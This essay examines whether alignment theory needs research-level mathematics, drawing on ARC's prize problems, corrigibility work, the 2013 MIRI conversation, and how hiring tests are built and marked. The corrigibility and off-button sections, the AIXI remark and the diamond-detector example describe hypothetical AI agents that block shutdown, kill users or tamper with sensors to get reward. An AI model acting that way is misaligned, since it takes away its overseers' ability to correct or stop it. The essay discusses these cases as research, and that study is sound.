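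By 2023 some of the definitions were exact enough to produce hard problems that people could work on without knowing about alignment. ARC offered prizes for two of them, both about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. In a small example, three quantities each have variance 1, the covariance between the first and second is 0.9, as is the covariance between the second and third, and the task is to guess the covariance between the first and third. Under the presumption of independence, the guess would be zero. But with that guess, "first minus second plus third" would have a variance of 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, and a variance cannot be negative. Any guess between 0.62 and 1 avoids the contradiction. ARC wanted fast algorithms that could find consistent guesses for enormous matrices with only a few known entries.

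The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s matrix completion prize problems were research-level mathematics. Under the rules in *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, ARC expected submissions to be as clear as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Nobody solved either problem completely. ARC gave three partial prizes of $500, one to Princeton professor Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, according to its *Matrix completion prize results*.

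The more important result came from Eric Neyman at ARC, who proved that ARC had been asking for too much. ARC wanted an estimator that, once given a proof that a quantity is never negative for any input, would never give a negative estimate for it. Neyman showed that no fast estimator can do this and meet ARC's other requirements, unless two classes of computational problems that experts believe to be different are the same. ARC therefore weakened the condition, so that the estimator only has to respect a proof about the particular input it is given. This is the best evidence in ARC's history for a high mathematical requirement, because the researchers learned from a hard theorem that their definition was wrong. A team without research-level mathematics might have spent years looking for an estimator that probably does not exist.

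ARC's current, more concrete goal is to estimate a network's average output, the question behind the toy problem, at least as well as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the matching sampling principle. The principle is roughly that every network has a short explanation that would let a suitable algorithm do this. In the first version, the "explanation" could simply be the right answer, written down in advance. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the algorithm to answer a question drawn at random from a set too large for a short explanation to list all the answers. Spotting such a loophole takes no advanced mathematics, but it does require the ability to read a statement of the form "for every network there is an explanation such that for every level of error..." and look for a trivial way to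 satisfy it.

The proofs need more advanced mathematics. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights. Like the repaired rule in the toy problem, its method carries averages and covariances from layer to layer. It can also carry cumulants of third order and above, which are zero for a bell curve and so measure how far a distribution departs from one. To carry these quantities through each layer, the method expands the neurons' response as a series of Hermite polynomials, which suit bell curves particularly well. The paper proves that, for a network *n* neurons wide, the method needs about *n* times less computation than sampling to reach the same error.

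The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a polynomial response and a sufficiently small target error. The method beat sampling in experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, using the same kind of neuron as the toy problem. It did so across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The full proofs fill a technical supplement, and writing them unaided probably required research-level mathematics.

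Yet large parts of ARC's plan are still in prose. Mike Winer, who co-wrote the paper, gives his personal view of them in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC requires its estimators to be "mechanistic", roughly meaning that they must never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, but it has no clear definition of the word. The plan to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reason is further behind. This is the part closest to the example of the diamond and the camera, and Winer says nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined conjecture.

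Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align an AI to. Productive work on it requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and at least a decent understanding of alignment more broadly, and few people have both. Five years after the report on the diamond, ARC needs research-level mathematics to make progress on the questions it has been able to state, but it has not yet been able to state its original question.

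### Two ideas that began in prose

Two of the best-known ideas in alignment started as conceptual work, and mathematicians took them up later. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro argued for a version of this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012, both arguing mainly in words.

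A simplified example shows what formalisation can add. A machine can shut down, which is one outcome, or stay on and then choose among nine others. If the value of each of the ten outcomes is drawn at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice nine times out of ten. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind. They showed that the tendency depends on a symmetry in the environment, where one choice keeps more options open than another, and stated exactly when it holds, which the prose versions of the argument had left unclear.

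But the theorem is about agents that choose perfectly and whose goals vary evenly over the possibilities. Training does not produce perfect agents, and developers do not draw goals at random. Turner himself later warned against using the result to forecast what trained systems will do. Whether the original worry applies to real AI systems is still mostly a question about how training works.

A system is corrigible if it doesn't resist when people correct it or switch it off. In 2015 Soares and three co-authors, including the MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, described in words how such a system should behave. It should tolerate shutdown, not deceive or manipulate its operators, keep its safety measures working, and build the same properties into any new system it creates. They then tried to specify an agent that would behave this way.

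One of the proposals they examined shows why the attempt was useful. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of value if it keeps running and none if someone presses its off button. It would give up almost 10 units to block the button. If its designers add a bonus of 10 units for when someone presses the button, the agent becomes indifferent to being switched off. But it also has no reason to maintain the button. If the wire corrodes and repairing it would use up 0.1 units, the agent leaves it broken. This flaw is easy to miss when the proposal is described only in prose. The four authors found no proposal that met all their requirements.

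Their model also left out much of what they had asked for. It had a button but no account of what counts as manipulating a person, and that gap is still open. Winer lists the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem that ARC's tools would have to deal with.

These cases are good evidence that someone can make an important contribution without proving new theorems. They are weaker evidence about people with no mathematics, because almost everyone involved had some. Omohundro had a doctorate in physics, and Stuart Armstrong, one of the corrigibility authors, had one in mathematics. Soares and Yudkowsky had no doctorates, but Soares had taught himself from MIRI's textbooks and Yudkowsky had already co-written formal work on self-modifying agents. Kosoy, whose requirements are the strictest, came to alignment with a bachelor's degree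 in mathematics and a career in computer-vision software. They could all see what a precise version of an idea would look like.

### Checking an argument in prose

Someone who favours a high requirement could answer that citing these two ideas reflects survivorship bias. For each informal argument that held up, dozens may have failed, and a person who cannot formalise cannot tell which kind they have produced. Petillo makes a related point in introducing the interview with Kosoy, saying that informal questions let everybody join in, but the disagreements then become a clash of intuitions that nobody can settle.

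This is the most serious objection to hiring people for conceptual work alone, and ARC's experience only partly answers it. ARC could judge prose proposals for its contest because it had a fixed test, which was whether anyone could describe a situation in which the strategy produced a dishonest reporter. But the judges had spent a long time on the problem and could have made a proposal or a counterexample more precise if they had needed to. A proposal from someone who cannot do this takes up the time of someone who can. In a group of two or three researchers, that is a significant loss of time, so the argument about supervision applies here too.

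Checking seldom needs research-level mathematics, though. A checker can find the flaw in the off-button proposal with a little arithmetic about expected values, and the loophole in the matching sampling principle by reading carefully. Neyman's theorem is the exception among these examples. Mostly, a checker has to be able to state an argument precisely and then try to break it.

In formal alignment work, a proof can be correct even though the problem is no longer relevant to AI, and a referee who checks only the proof will not notice. One participant in the *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* discussion thought that many problems in agent foundations are either too ill-defined to work on or too hard to solve, and gave counterlogicals as an example. These are statements about what would follow if some mathematical truth were false, such as "if 7 were not prime". Some theories of decision-making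 seem to need them, but there is no such object to study, so somebody first has to argue philosophically about which properties it should have. A working mathematician in the discussion agreed. On this view, the difficulty is finding a formal version that is both tractable and relevant to AI.

### Where the claim holds

A project needs research-level mathematics when its next step is to prove a bound like that of Wu and colleagues or an impossibility result like Neyman's. A person no longer has to do all of that mathematics, because AI systems now prove theorems that would once have established a mathematician's career.

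In practice, the claim also holds for a whole job when the open problems are already mathematical and the researcher will work alone. Kosoy's post at ALTER was close to this, so her requirement makes sense there. It would make less sense for a supervised job on the same agenda.

Not every researcher at ARC needs research-level mathematics. In 2023 ARC described its work as ranging from purely mathematical problems to quite informal ones, with many in between. It usually broke problems into smaller pieces, and researchers checked in with an adviser about twice a week. With this support, a newcomer with mathematical maturity can do useful work on a piece that someone else has defined. At Timaeus, theorists are more likely than experimentalists to need research-level mathematics.

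Choosing questions and making first attempts at definitions do not require research-level mathematics, least of all in agendas that are still mostly philosophical. They do seem to require mathematical maturity, since it is hard to name a successful piece of conceptual work in alignment theory that was not written or checked by someone who had it. A group of mathematically mature people who had never proved anything new could probably have written ARC's 2021 report and perhaps its 2022 paper, but they would probably still be looking for the estimator that Neyman ruled out.

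## Is mathematical talent enough?

Someone who could prove a theorem like Neyman's might still be bad at choosing questions or finding definitions. People in the field have argued since at least 2013 about whether a very strong mathematician would do good alignment theory. They have had little data, so they have mostly argued about which other abilities the work needs and whether mathematicians tend to have them.

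### The 2013 conversation

In October 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser represented MIRI at a meeting with three people who had doubts about its strategy (MIRI 2014): Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and now head of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so its exact wording deserves little weight.

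Muehlhauser said that technical research attracted very intelligent people more easily than strategy research did, and that he wanted the smartest people in the world working on the problem. In the full transcript of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Steinhardt called this "a bit oversimplified". He said that people have different skills and that he was not sure mathematicians had the best ones for this work.

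MIRI never really answered Steinhardt. When he brought up mathematicians again near the end, Muehlhauser called the choice a tactical question that he would love to discuss, then moved on to whether the research should be public.

When asked what he had that academics lacked, Yudkowsky said he did not really know, and that if he could describe the scarce skill exactly he would have written exercises for it. His best example was attacking your own ideas. Computer-security researchers design a system and then try to break it, but in his experience people who proposed designs for safe AI hardly ever did. For instance, they did not notice that AIXI, the idealised agent that Kosoy criticises, would kill its user to hold down its own reward button.

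Mathematicians ought to be good at criticising ideas, since they spend much of their training looking for counterexamples. But Yudkowsky complained that people who criticise ideas well in their own field stop doing so when the subject is AI.

Yudkowsky's visitors were unconvinced. Karnofsky thought people were careless about the subject because they did not take it seriously, and that good academics would become careful once they did. Amodei found the argument circular, because all of Yudkowsky's examples came from MIRI's own subject. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky was judging people by whether they agreed with him, and advised MIRI to ignore the quality of a newcomer's proposals for at least the first hundred hours and look at more general skills. Yudkowsky then partly withdrew the claim. He said he had just assumed the problem was too hard for his first ideas to work, and had not been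 especially self-critical.

Steinhardt and Amodei also disagreed with Yudkowsky about who should turn the problems into mathematics. They thought a clear description in English was enough, because academics are trained to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky treasured people who could do that but did not expect to find many. He thought MIRI would have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before it could hand over the rest.

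The group then unintentionally ran a small test of this. Yudkowsky asked for an agent that pursues goals and can rewrite its own code, yet has no incentive to remove its off button. Steinhardt suggested a machine that reads a digit every thousand steps or so and stops if the digit is 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the computer and had nothing to do with the mind running on it. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that gets as much value as it can while always obeying the stop signal. Yudkowsky asked whether this agent would put its own hand in the way if it saw a person's hand moving towards the button. Steinhardt agreed that it would. His definition was precise, but an agent could fully satisfy it and still prevent anyone from switching it off.

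This is decent evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because Steinhardt was very able and still needed several rounds of discussion with someone who had thought about the problem for years, though the rounds took only minutes. By the end, Steinhardt could explain that he thought the hard version had to wait because nobody had a good way to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's own attempt at the off-button problem also failed two years later.

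Yudkowsky's alternative was to hand over problems that are already exact, but an exact problem may not be one that a real AI would face. MIRI's main example at the time was the Löbian obstacle. Roughly, a system that acts only on what it can prove cannot in general prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, so it has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky valued this problem because it was "crisp and mathy, and people can work on it", but he thought it quite possible that a real AI would never run into it. A mathematician could therefore have solved it brilliantly and done little for alignment, beyond whatever the solution taught people about systems that reason about themselves.

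### Paying Terence Tao

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the 2006 Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40. People in alignment came to use his name as shorthand for the most talented people alive, and for years people suggested hiring him.

The most detailed version is Greg Colbourn's *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (2023), drafted between November 2021 and November 2022. He proposed offering people like Tao about $5 million each to work on alignment for a year, and was willing to go much higher. They would be paid for their time and effort, whatever the results. They would first attend a two-week retreat, with one week for reading and one for talking to alignment researchers, and those who showed real interest would get the longer offer. Colbourn thought it silly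 to supervise them like junior researchers, because they would be invited for being smarter than their hosts. To avoid arguing about pure mathematics, he was also happy to let a panel of alignment researchers choose its own dream team.

Yudkowsky rejected the idea in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. In the passage, which Colbourn quotes, he writes that you cannot pay $5 million each to "legible geniuses from other fields" and expect great alignment work. By "legible" he means that outsiders can easily see the achievement. He gives several reasons:

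- These people made their names in fields where they could quickly find out whether a result was good, and they might do worse where they can't.
- They chose such fields, even if humanity needed a genius somewhere else more.
- Whatever rare quality the work needs, they probably lack it, simply because it is rare.
- They could not tell good alignment work from bad, and neither could the people paying them.

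The first of these fits mathematics better than it might seem. A research mathematician can take years to find a proof, but other experts can usually agree on whether it is right, whereas nobody can check a definition of "manipulation" that way. The second is weaker, since most people choose a field before they know much about the alternatives. The last is the most damaging to Colbourn's plan, because the only way to judge the results was to ask the researchers whose lack of progress was the reason for the plan.

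Yudkowsky did not think Tao would be useless. P., a user of the LessWrong forum, quotes him as saying of Tao, "We'd absolutely pay him if he showed up" wanting to work on the problem. Yudkowsky's advisers had told him that money does not get people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them. His two statements are compatible if he thought someone who came out of interest was much more likely to do well than someone who came for the money.

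In June 2022 P. drafted an email to Tao and asked other users for reasons not to send it. Several thought it pushy, and one with a background in mathematics warned that Tao had probably learned to ignore strangers who tell him how to spend his time. P. then heard that someone with a better chance would approach Tao. The thread contains no report of what happened.

Its readers also questioned the claim that money does not work. Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a hedge fund, and Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. But Colbourn admits that the medallists were still working close to their old research. There is therefore less evidence that money can change what mathematicians think about than that it can change where they work.

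Others asked why it had to be Tao. A commenter on *Terry Tao is hosting an AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* had heard him suggested several times a year, and the only reason given was that "he's famous for being very smart". In P.'s thread, one user preferred Maxim Kontsevich, also a Fields medallist, who had at least shown some interest in whether machines would match human mathematicians. Another user wanted to approach young people who had done impressive technical work and were less busy and less famous.

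### Where else the scarce skill might be

In a related forum discussion from the same period, one commenter argued that a lack of mathematical thinking was not holding alignment back. In the commenter's view, the people with interesting ideas had usually long been curious about philosophy and big questions, and were good at using what they knew to make predictions in unfamiliar territory. The commenter saw mathematics as the exploration of territory that is already mapped, and would have been more excited about Tao if Tao had forecast political events as a hobby.

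An opponent replied that the most famous mathematicians are famous for inventing new areas of mathematics, and that forecasting mostly involves combining data with expert opinion. Someone else pointed to a blog post in which Terence Tao uses mathematics to analyse how a boat can sail into the wind, or faster than it. Another participant said that building a simple model of something messy was one of the main skills they looked for in conceptual work. This skill is close to finding definitions, the second step of a theoretical project.

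The first commenter then conceded that mathematical genius might be quite highly correlated with talent for alignment, especially in people who invent new kinds of mathematics, and that offering them money might still be worthwhile. But the commenter doubted that people could use this potential after a whole career in pure mathematics.

Colbourn could be right that top mathematicians are a good place to look for outstanding alignment theorists, even if Yudkowsky is right that any particular one would probably disappoint. As an invented example, suppose that talent for mathematics and talent for alignment theory both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. Someone who is one in a million at mathematics would then, on average, be in about the top 1% for alignment theory. If "outstanding" means a level that only about one person in 30,000 reaches, the mathematician has a 3% chance of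 being outstanding at alignment theory, nearly a thousand times the chance for someone picked at random. A less gifted mathematician who had already found a real flaw in an alignment proposal might well be a better candidate than those Colbourn and Yudkowsky were discussing.

### What a trial would have to show

Colbourn replied that Yudkowsky might be right but that somebody should find out, though nobody did. He privately approached people and organisations, but none wanted to run even the two-week retreat. He thought they were probably afraid of the possible harm. He had himself listed the risks that recruits might move on to making AI more powerful, or produce clever but irrelevant research that everyone felt obliged to take seriously. By the time he published the proposal, he thought a worldwide halt to the development of general AI was more urgent.

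A small trial would have provided little evidence. With a 3% success rate, five recruits would all fail 86% of the time, even though the programme was a sensible gamble. P. had imagined a list of a hundred people like Tao. Recruiting all of them would make at least one success very likely, but at Colbourn's price it would cost $500 million.

The organisers would also need to separate people who declined or lost interest from people who tried and failed, because only the second group provides evidence about talent. They would need a comparison group with the same time and advisers, such as good doctoral students who already cared about the problem. Otherwise a success might only show that a year of full-time work helps. The retreat is also rather short for judging anybody, since two working weeks are about eighty hours, which is less than Steinhardt's first hundred hours.

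Judging the work would be the hardest part. The commenter who preferred forecasters thought that alignment researchers could recognise promise after a trial, much as English professors could tell whether Tao had a talent for writing. The opponent found it laughable that a field with no solution to its main problem might decide that Tao was not a good fit. How well researchers could judge a trial depends on the task. The organisers could set tasks with a fixed test, like ARC's 2021 problem about the diamond and the camera, and remove the names so that a Fields Medal did not sway the judges. A new definition or question is much harder to mark, and the organisers might have to wait years to see whether other researchers found a use for it.

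The closest thing to a real test of whether mathematical talent is enough was Scott Aaronson's move into alignment. Aaronson, a leading theoretical computer scientist, had once said that only an irresistible technical problem would get him to work on it. In 2022, after commenters on his blog asked him what it would take and OpenAI made him an offer, he agreed to spend a year there. His best-known project was a way to mark text written by a language model so that the model's owner can recognise it later.

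A language model gives each possible next word a probability *p*, and ordinary software then picks one at random. Aaronson's method uses a secret key to give each word a number *r* between 0 and 1 that looks random, and picks the word with the largest *r*^(1/*p*). Each word is still chosen with probability *p*, so a reader notices nothing. But the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*. For example, if two words are equally likely, the chosen one has an average *r* of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Over a few hundred words, someone with the key can usually detect these higher values.

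Scott Aaronson's scheme for watermarking a language model's text is elegant and useful, and he devised it soon after entering the field. It helps catch people who pass off a model's writing as their own, though it does not change the model's goals. One person's experience proves little, but it fits the worry that a brilliant theorist will work on the part of a problem that has a clean solution.

### The 2026 discussion

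By 2026, the question was more what to do with mathematicians than whether anyone could attract them. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* described mathematicians who feared for their jobs because amateurs were getting career-defining theorems from AI systems. Senior researchers were leaving for AI companies, some without having thought about the dangers for even five minutes. The post mainly aimed to give these researchers pause, and recruiting them to alignment was "much more of a stretch goal".

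Some mathematicians had moved to safety work. The same mathematician reported that Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, left to work on safety at OpenAI. It is too early to judge what he will do there. Another participant was leaving a postdoctoral post in mathematical physics to work on AI safety. This participant reported that Resolution, one of the organisations trying to recruit mathematicians, had stopped taking applications for its learning theory team because it had too many to process.

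*AI safety for mathematicians* (2026), an essay alkjash wrote with help from AI models, makes the most optimistic case for the newcomers. alkjash argues that AI models can now do much of the technical work, so people mostly contribute research taste, including an eye for the most beautiful formalisations, and "There's nobody with better taste than mathematicians." The essay also describes practical effectiveness in the wider world as easy to learn compared with algebraic geometry.

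Mathematicians have excellent taste in mathematics, but they acquired it by seeing which ideas led to other good mathematics, and it is not obvious that the same ideas keep an AI system safe. Steinhardt's second definition of the off button was neat and general, but its flaw was that the agent could block your hand. Noticing that flaw takes a different kind of attention. Mathematicians may well have it, but their publications do not show it.

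One participant in the discussion thought that the important part of the problem required a theory of what a mind is, reached partly by introspection, and did not believe that one could "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". To this participant, people did not seem inclined to spend years on a hard question without reducing it to one they could solve. The participant's two examples of people who do stay with such questions were mathematicians, Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze, both known for rebuilding the foundations of their subjects. The participant also allowed that the whole view might be a delusion, which is hard to rule out when the problem cannot be described to anyone else.

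Other participants thought the problems themselves were the obstacle. The critic of counterlogicals, supported by a working mathematician, compared the hardest problems to those of computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot do. Programs are so varied that most questions about all of them are hopeless, so researchers make progress by finding special classes with enough structure. Agent foundations has relied on proofs about programs from the beginning, including in MIRI's work on agents that build their own successors. More talent will not help much with a question that nobody can answer for all programs, but it may help someone find a narrower question, if they can also tell whether it still matters for AI.

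Lionel Levine, a mathematician known for his work on chip-firing, a kind of game played on networks, responded by releasing a public collection of open problems called MAIS (Math for AI Safety), where mathematicians could work on them together. The AI models Claude and GPT had generated the problems while he was writing a survey to invite mathematicians into AI safety. They filled more than 100 pages and were organised into eight research agendas.

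A collection like this gives newcomers somewhere to start, which MIRI in 2013 could offer only by spending months on each problem. Precise questions are now easy to generate, but somebody still has to decide which of them deserve a year of a good mathematician's time. Another participant asked whether the old strategy of attracting people with small, appealing problems had ever produced useful work or persuaded anyone of the larger argument, and nobody in the discussion named a case.

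### Open problems and useful problems

ARC had run into the same difficulty in 2023. A reader of its job advert that year had looked at the paper on heuristic estimators, which are proposed algorithms for revising a guess in light of informal arguments, and could not see why anyone would want one. The paper mainly contributed a set of open problems and mentioned machine learning only briefly, in its last appendix.

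The reader pointed out that being open does not make a problem interesting, because countless random mathematical statements are open too. Mathematicians care about famous open problems for other reasons. For example, a proof may seem to require a new insight, the result may imply many others, or the statement may itself have made a confused idea precise. The only reason the reader could find to drop their own work for ARC's was trust in a plan that ARC had not yet published.

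ARC called this a reasonable view and accepted that its explanations so far had been unclear and incomplete. It then described how a heuristic estimator could help train a model never to take a catastrophic action, given a reliable but slow way to check whether an action would be catastrophic. The estimator could work out the probability of even a very rare failure from the model's internals, without waiting for one to occur. Developers could search for the kinds of situation in which that probability is highest, then adjust the model's weights to lower it. In principle, this would even cover situations that people could recognise but not stage in a laboratory, such as a real opportunity for the model to seize power.

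This explains well what an estimator would be for, although it assumes that someone can build one and that the slow check can be trusted. ARC needed only a few paragraphs to explain it, which suggests that the paper could have included the explanation. The reader admitted that the paper confused them and that they hadn't spent much time trying to understand all of it, but also said that the job had many attractions. They wanted a reason to believe that these particular problems mattered, and a strong mathematician with other things to work on would probably want one too.

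## How a proof-based work test is built and marked

A proof-based work test is a selection task whose answers are proofs, counterexamples or solutions to mathematical problems. In 2023, for example, ARC's applicants had to start with three hours of puzzles. Alignment theory groups have published a fair amount about when they set such tests, but only a few of their questions and almost nothing about how they mark the answers. Mathematics programmes for school students and a project that referees AI-written proofs have been more open about marking.

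### ARC since 2022

In early 2022, ARC advertised a hiring process on the Alignment Forum with interviews of one to two hours each, followed by a paid day of sample work. On its website, it described a single two-hour remote interview followed by a day on site. ARC did not mention a written test in either description, and in both it said it preferred a longer trial where possible.

A long interview suits work like the diamond problem, because the interviewer can play the breaker and see what the applicant does when a proposal fails. However, 50 two-hour interviews would have taken 100 hours of staff time at an organisation with two researchers.

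In 2023 ARC's hiring process began with the three-hour test, which applicants did at home. A 30-minute phone call on non-technical matters and a one-day onsite interview followed, and ARC aimed to decide within six weeks. A reader asked whether it was looking for olympiad-level theorists or just people who could handle graduate mathematics. ARC replied that the questions varied but were generally easier than olympiad problems, and that graduates with a relevant background should find them accessible. It said it ultimately cared about research ability rather than solving self-contained problems under time pressure, so it also considered other evidence, such as a research record. It acknowledged that research ability is very hard to assess.

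Fairly easy puzzles are a good way to check whether someone has the basic mathematics. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones can solve a puzzle. Solving it multiplies the odds that an applicant is suitable by 4.5, and failing divides them by 8. Suppose also that 5% of suitable applicants and 0.5% of unsuitable ones can solve an olympiad problem. Solving that is stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds by 10, but 95% of suitable applicants fail, and the employer learns almost nothing from their failure. An easy test, however, cannot rank the people who do well on it.

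The Alignment Research Center's current hiring page describes the ten-week visits but not how the center chooses visitors, so applicants cannot tell from the page whether they will have to solve puzzles.

### Questions from individual mentors

For its winter 2022 programme, MATS listed 17 mentors and published separate selection questions for each stream. It assessed each application independently and warned that a strong application to one stream might be better than moderate applications to several.

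Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares, who ran a stream together, set questions that required no theorems. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* reproduces them. Applicants had to attempt at least one of two hard problems. In one, they chose an alignment proposal and a specific task for the AI, such as protecting a diamond in a vault, and described the training process in detail. They then took two or three of Yudkowsky's arguments for expecting disaster and worked out what each would mean for that proposal, whether it was valid, and what might get around it.

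The other problem replaced human values with a much simpler goal. The applicant had to describe a machine that would use an infinitely fast computer to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. An applicant might start with something like AIXI, which considers programs that predict the results of its actions, and have it pick the actions predicted to lead to the most diamond. Unlimited computing power makes this search possible. But the programs predict sensor readings, so somebody still has to write the code that looks inside a program and counts the diamond. If the applicant uses the reading on a diamond detector instead, the machine does best by tampering with the detector. Hebbar and Soares asked for detailed pseudocode because a description in words often hides such difficulties.

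Hebbar and Soares also wanted applicants to list every difficulty they had noticed and explain which ideas had failed and why, without worrying about polish. Someone who never got past the detector but explained the trouble clearly would have shown the habit of attacking one's own ideas, which Yudkowsky found so rare in 2013. Hebbar and Soares expected good answers to be valuable as research, and MIRI offered prizes, probably of about $5,000 for excellent ones. A further question, on summarising someone else's research in a few hundred words, was mainly meant to find good explainers.

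This is a much better sample of conceptual work than a puzzle. But only someone who has thought hard about the problem can mark it, and applicants who already knew the alignment literature had a large advantage. A physicist who had never heard of the proposals might have done well on ARC's puzzles and still had nothing to write for Hebbar and Soares.

Kosoy was also a mentor in 2022, and her tests are closer to ordinary mathematics. For her stream in the following year's round, MATS's *Agent Foundations* lists experience proving difficult original theorems and making vague ideas rigorous, and includes a set of mathematical problems for applicants to answer. After the deadline, one reader wrote that they could probably write tedious proofs for two of the problems, with little insight that would apply elsewhere, and had no method for another. They wondered what knowledge or skill the problems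 were meant to test.

A setter needs to decide what the test is for before anyone sits it, because the aim determines how to mark a tedious proof. A correct but tedious proof deserves full marks if the aim is to check rigour, but not if it is to find people who look for the general reason behind a result.

Kosoy planned to give applicants to her mentorship programme about four weeks to solve the problems, from early April to 1 May, but she could not fund the programme in 2025. The online course in learning theory that year had a shorter entry test, and its organisers published the questions. They intended one question to be fairly straightforward and another to be challenging, and they welcomed partial solutions. They used the answers to choose students of similar ability and to set the difficulty of the teaching.

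Other groups set no mathematical problems, or at least advertise none. Dovetail began its 2025 selection with a 20-minute conversation, followed by a one-hour interview in which it and the applicant came up with possible projects. The applicant then spent six to ten hours writing a proposal for one of them and discussed it in another one-hour interview. Dovetail also treated the ten-week fellowship as an extended work trial, because newcomers took about six weeks to learn how the concepts of agent foundations relate to its research problems. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, selects people for its courses and fellowship by "estimated mathematical strength", according to its *Announcing* (2026). Its application form asks which difficult mathematical concepts the applicant has encountered, which gives confident writers some room to overstate their knowledge.

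*Research scientist and research engineer roles*, Timaeus's advert for its January 2026 hiring round, describes a paid four-hour assessment that simulates the work. In April, Timaeus listed an optional coding assessment, then a paid work test, followed by an interview and references.

### The designer's choices

A time limit of three hours, rather than four weeks, keeps the burden on applicants small and roughly equal, so that someone with a full-time job does not compete against someone with a free month. But it also rewards speed, which matters little in research. On a take-home test, the limit depends on the applicant's honesty, as does any rule against getting help from another person or an AI system.

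Mathematics programmes for school students have long used the untimed version. For its 2022 intake, the research programme PRIMES at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave applicants at least six weeks. Its *PRIMES Math Problem Set* (2021) allows any book or website but no help from other people, and advises applicants to think about the problems on and off over several days. *OTIS Application* (Chen, 2022), the entry problems for an olympiad training course, invites applicants who are stuck to email Chen for a hint, because the course works that way. This would suit a supervised research post fairly well, since a mentor could see how a newcomer uses a hint, which is not possible in a silent exam. A reasonable compromise on time is a long window with a stated number of hours, like Dovetail's six to ten.

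Set problems and open questions differ mainly in how easily they can be marked. A set problem has a known solution, so two markers can usually agree on how to mark an answer and compare one applicant with another. An open question also tests the early steps of a theoretical project, which a set problem does not, but the answers may differ so much that the marker has to compare a promising idea about diamonds with a careful criticism of someone else's proposal.

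If the test uses a known theorem, the setter can be sure that the statement is true and the proof is a reasonable length. But the applicant may have seen the proof in a lecture, and then the test measures memory. To avoid this, the setter can invent an object, define it in a few lines and ask what follows from the definition. No applicant will have seen the object before, so all of them have to learn some unfamiliar mathematics during the test.

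The wording then has to be very clear. One definition in the entry test for the learning theory course used the phrase "for any", and a reader asked whether the condition had to hold for every pair of states or only for some pair. It meant every pair. Even PRIMES, which has a lot of practice, changed four of its problems after publishing them. Three of the changes added that an answer could contain a finite sum instead of a single neat formula, and the last of these came 18 days before the deadline. An applicant could have spent weeks looking for a formula that nobody required. Someone other than the setter should take the test before applicants do, preferably someone from a different branch of mathematics.

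Payment matters most for long tests. In 2023, ARC promised to compensate applicants for their time when this was "logistically possible". Its evaluations project, later the separate organisation METR, paid for any test it expected to take more than an hour, the typical length of an interview, according to METR's *General Expression of Interest*. Dovetail's £200 for a proposal works out at £20 to £33 an hour, slightly more than the fellowship itself paid.

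At a hypothetical rate of $50 an hour, a three-hour test for 100 applicants costs $15,000, and marking the scripts at half an hour each takes a researcher more than a week. One way to economise is to test fewer people. *Our Hiring Process*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes a paid task of five to ten hours that comes only after three interviews. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving usually sets its work test straight after reading the applications, because it thinks a good test often reveals more than an impressive CV or a strong interview. Its *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) says that a test may take five hours and that grading a full round may take a week. It also reports that some people withdraw because the test shows them they would not like the work, which it considers a good thing, though puzzles would have this effect only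 if they resembled the job.

Epoch AI and Coefficient Giving both hide the applicant's name from the marker. This helps when a proof skips a step, because a marker who knows that the writer has a doctorate from a famous department will tend to assume the writer could fill it in, but may not assume this of a self-taught programmer. An employer who also cares about research records, as ARC does, can mark the answers before reading the CVs. Blind marking is hardly possible for a proposal like Dovetail's, because the interviewers helped the applicant come up with it.

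A pass mark based on total points can mislead. Suppose there are five problems worth seven points each. One applicant solves two completely and leaves the rest blank, for 14 points. Another makes a fair start on all five and gets three points for each, for a total of 15, without finishing a proof. For work that consists of finishing proofs, a better rule might be "at least one complete solution to a hard problem". Chen looks for people who are willing and able to solve olympiad problems and write them up cleanly, and does not add up scores. Mathcamp's *The Qualifying Quiz* similarly presents the summer programme's entrance problems as a way to get to know candidates through their mathematical writing.

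PRIMES encourages people to apply if they can solve at least half the problems. This threshold helps applicants decide whether to apply, but it does not bind the selectors. A middle course is to sort scripts into a few broad bands, as MATS did in 2026 with an optional test of research taste. The bands ran from "Below expectations" to "Exceeds" (*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 2026). Only later performance can show whether an employer has drawn the line in the right place.

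### A worked problem

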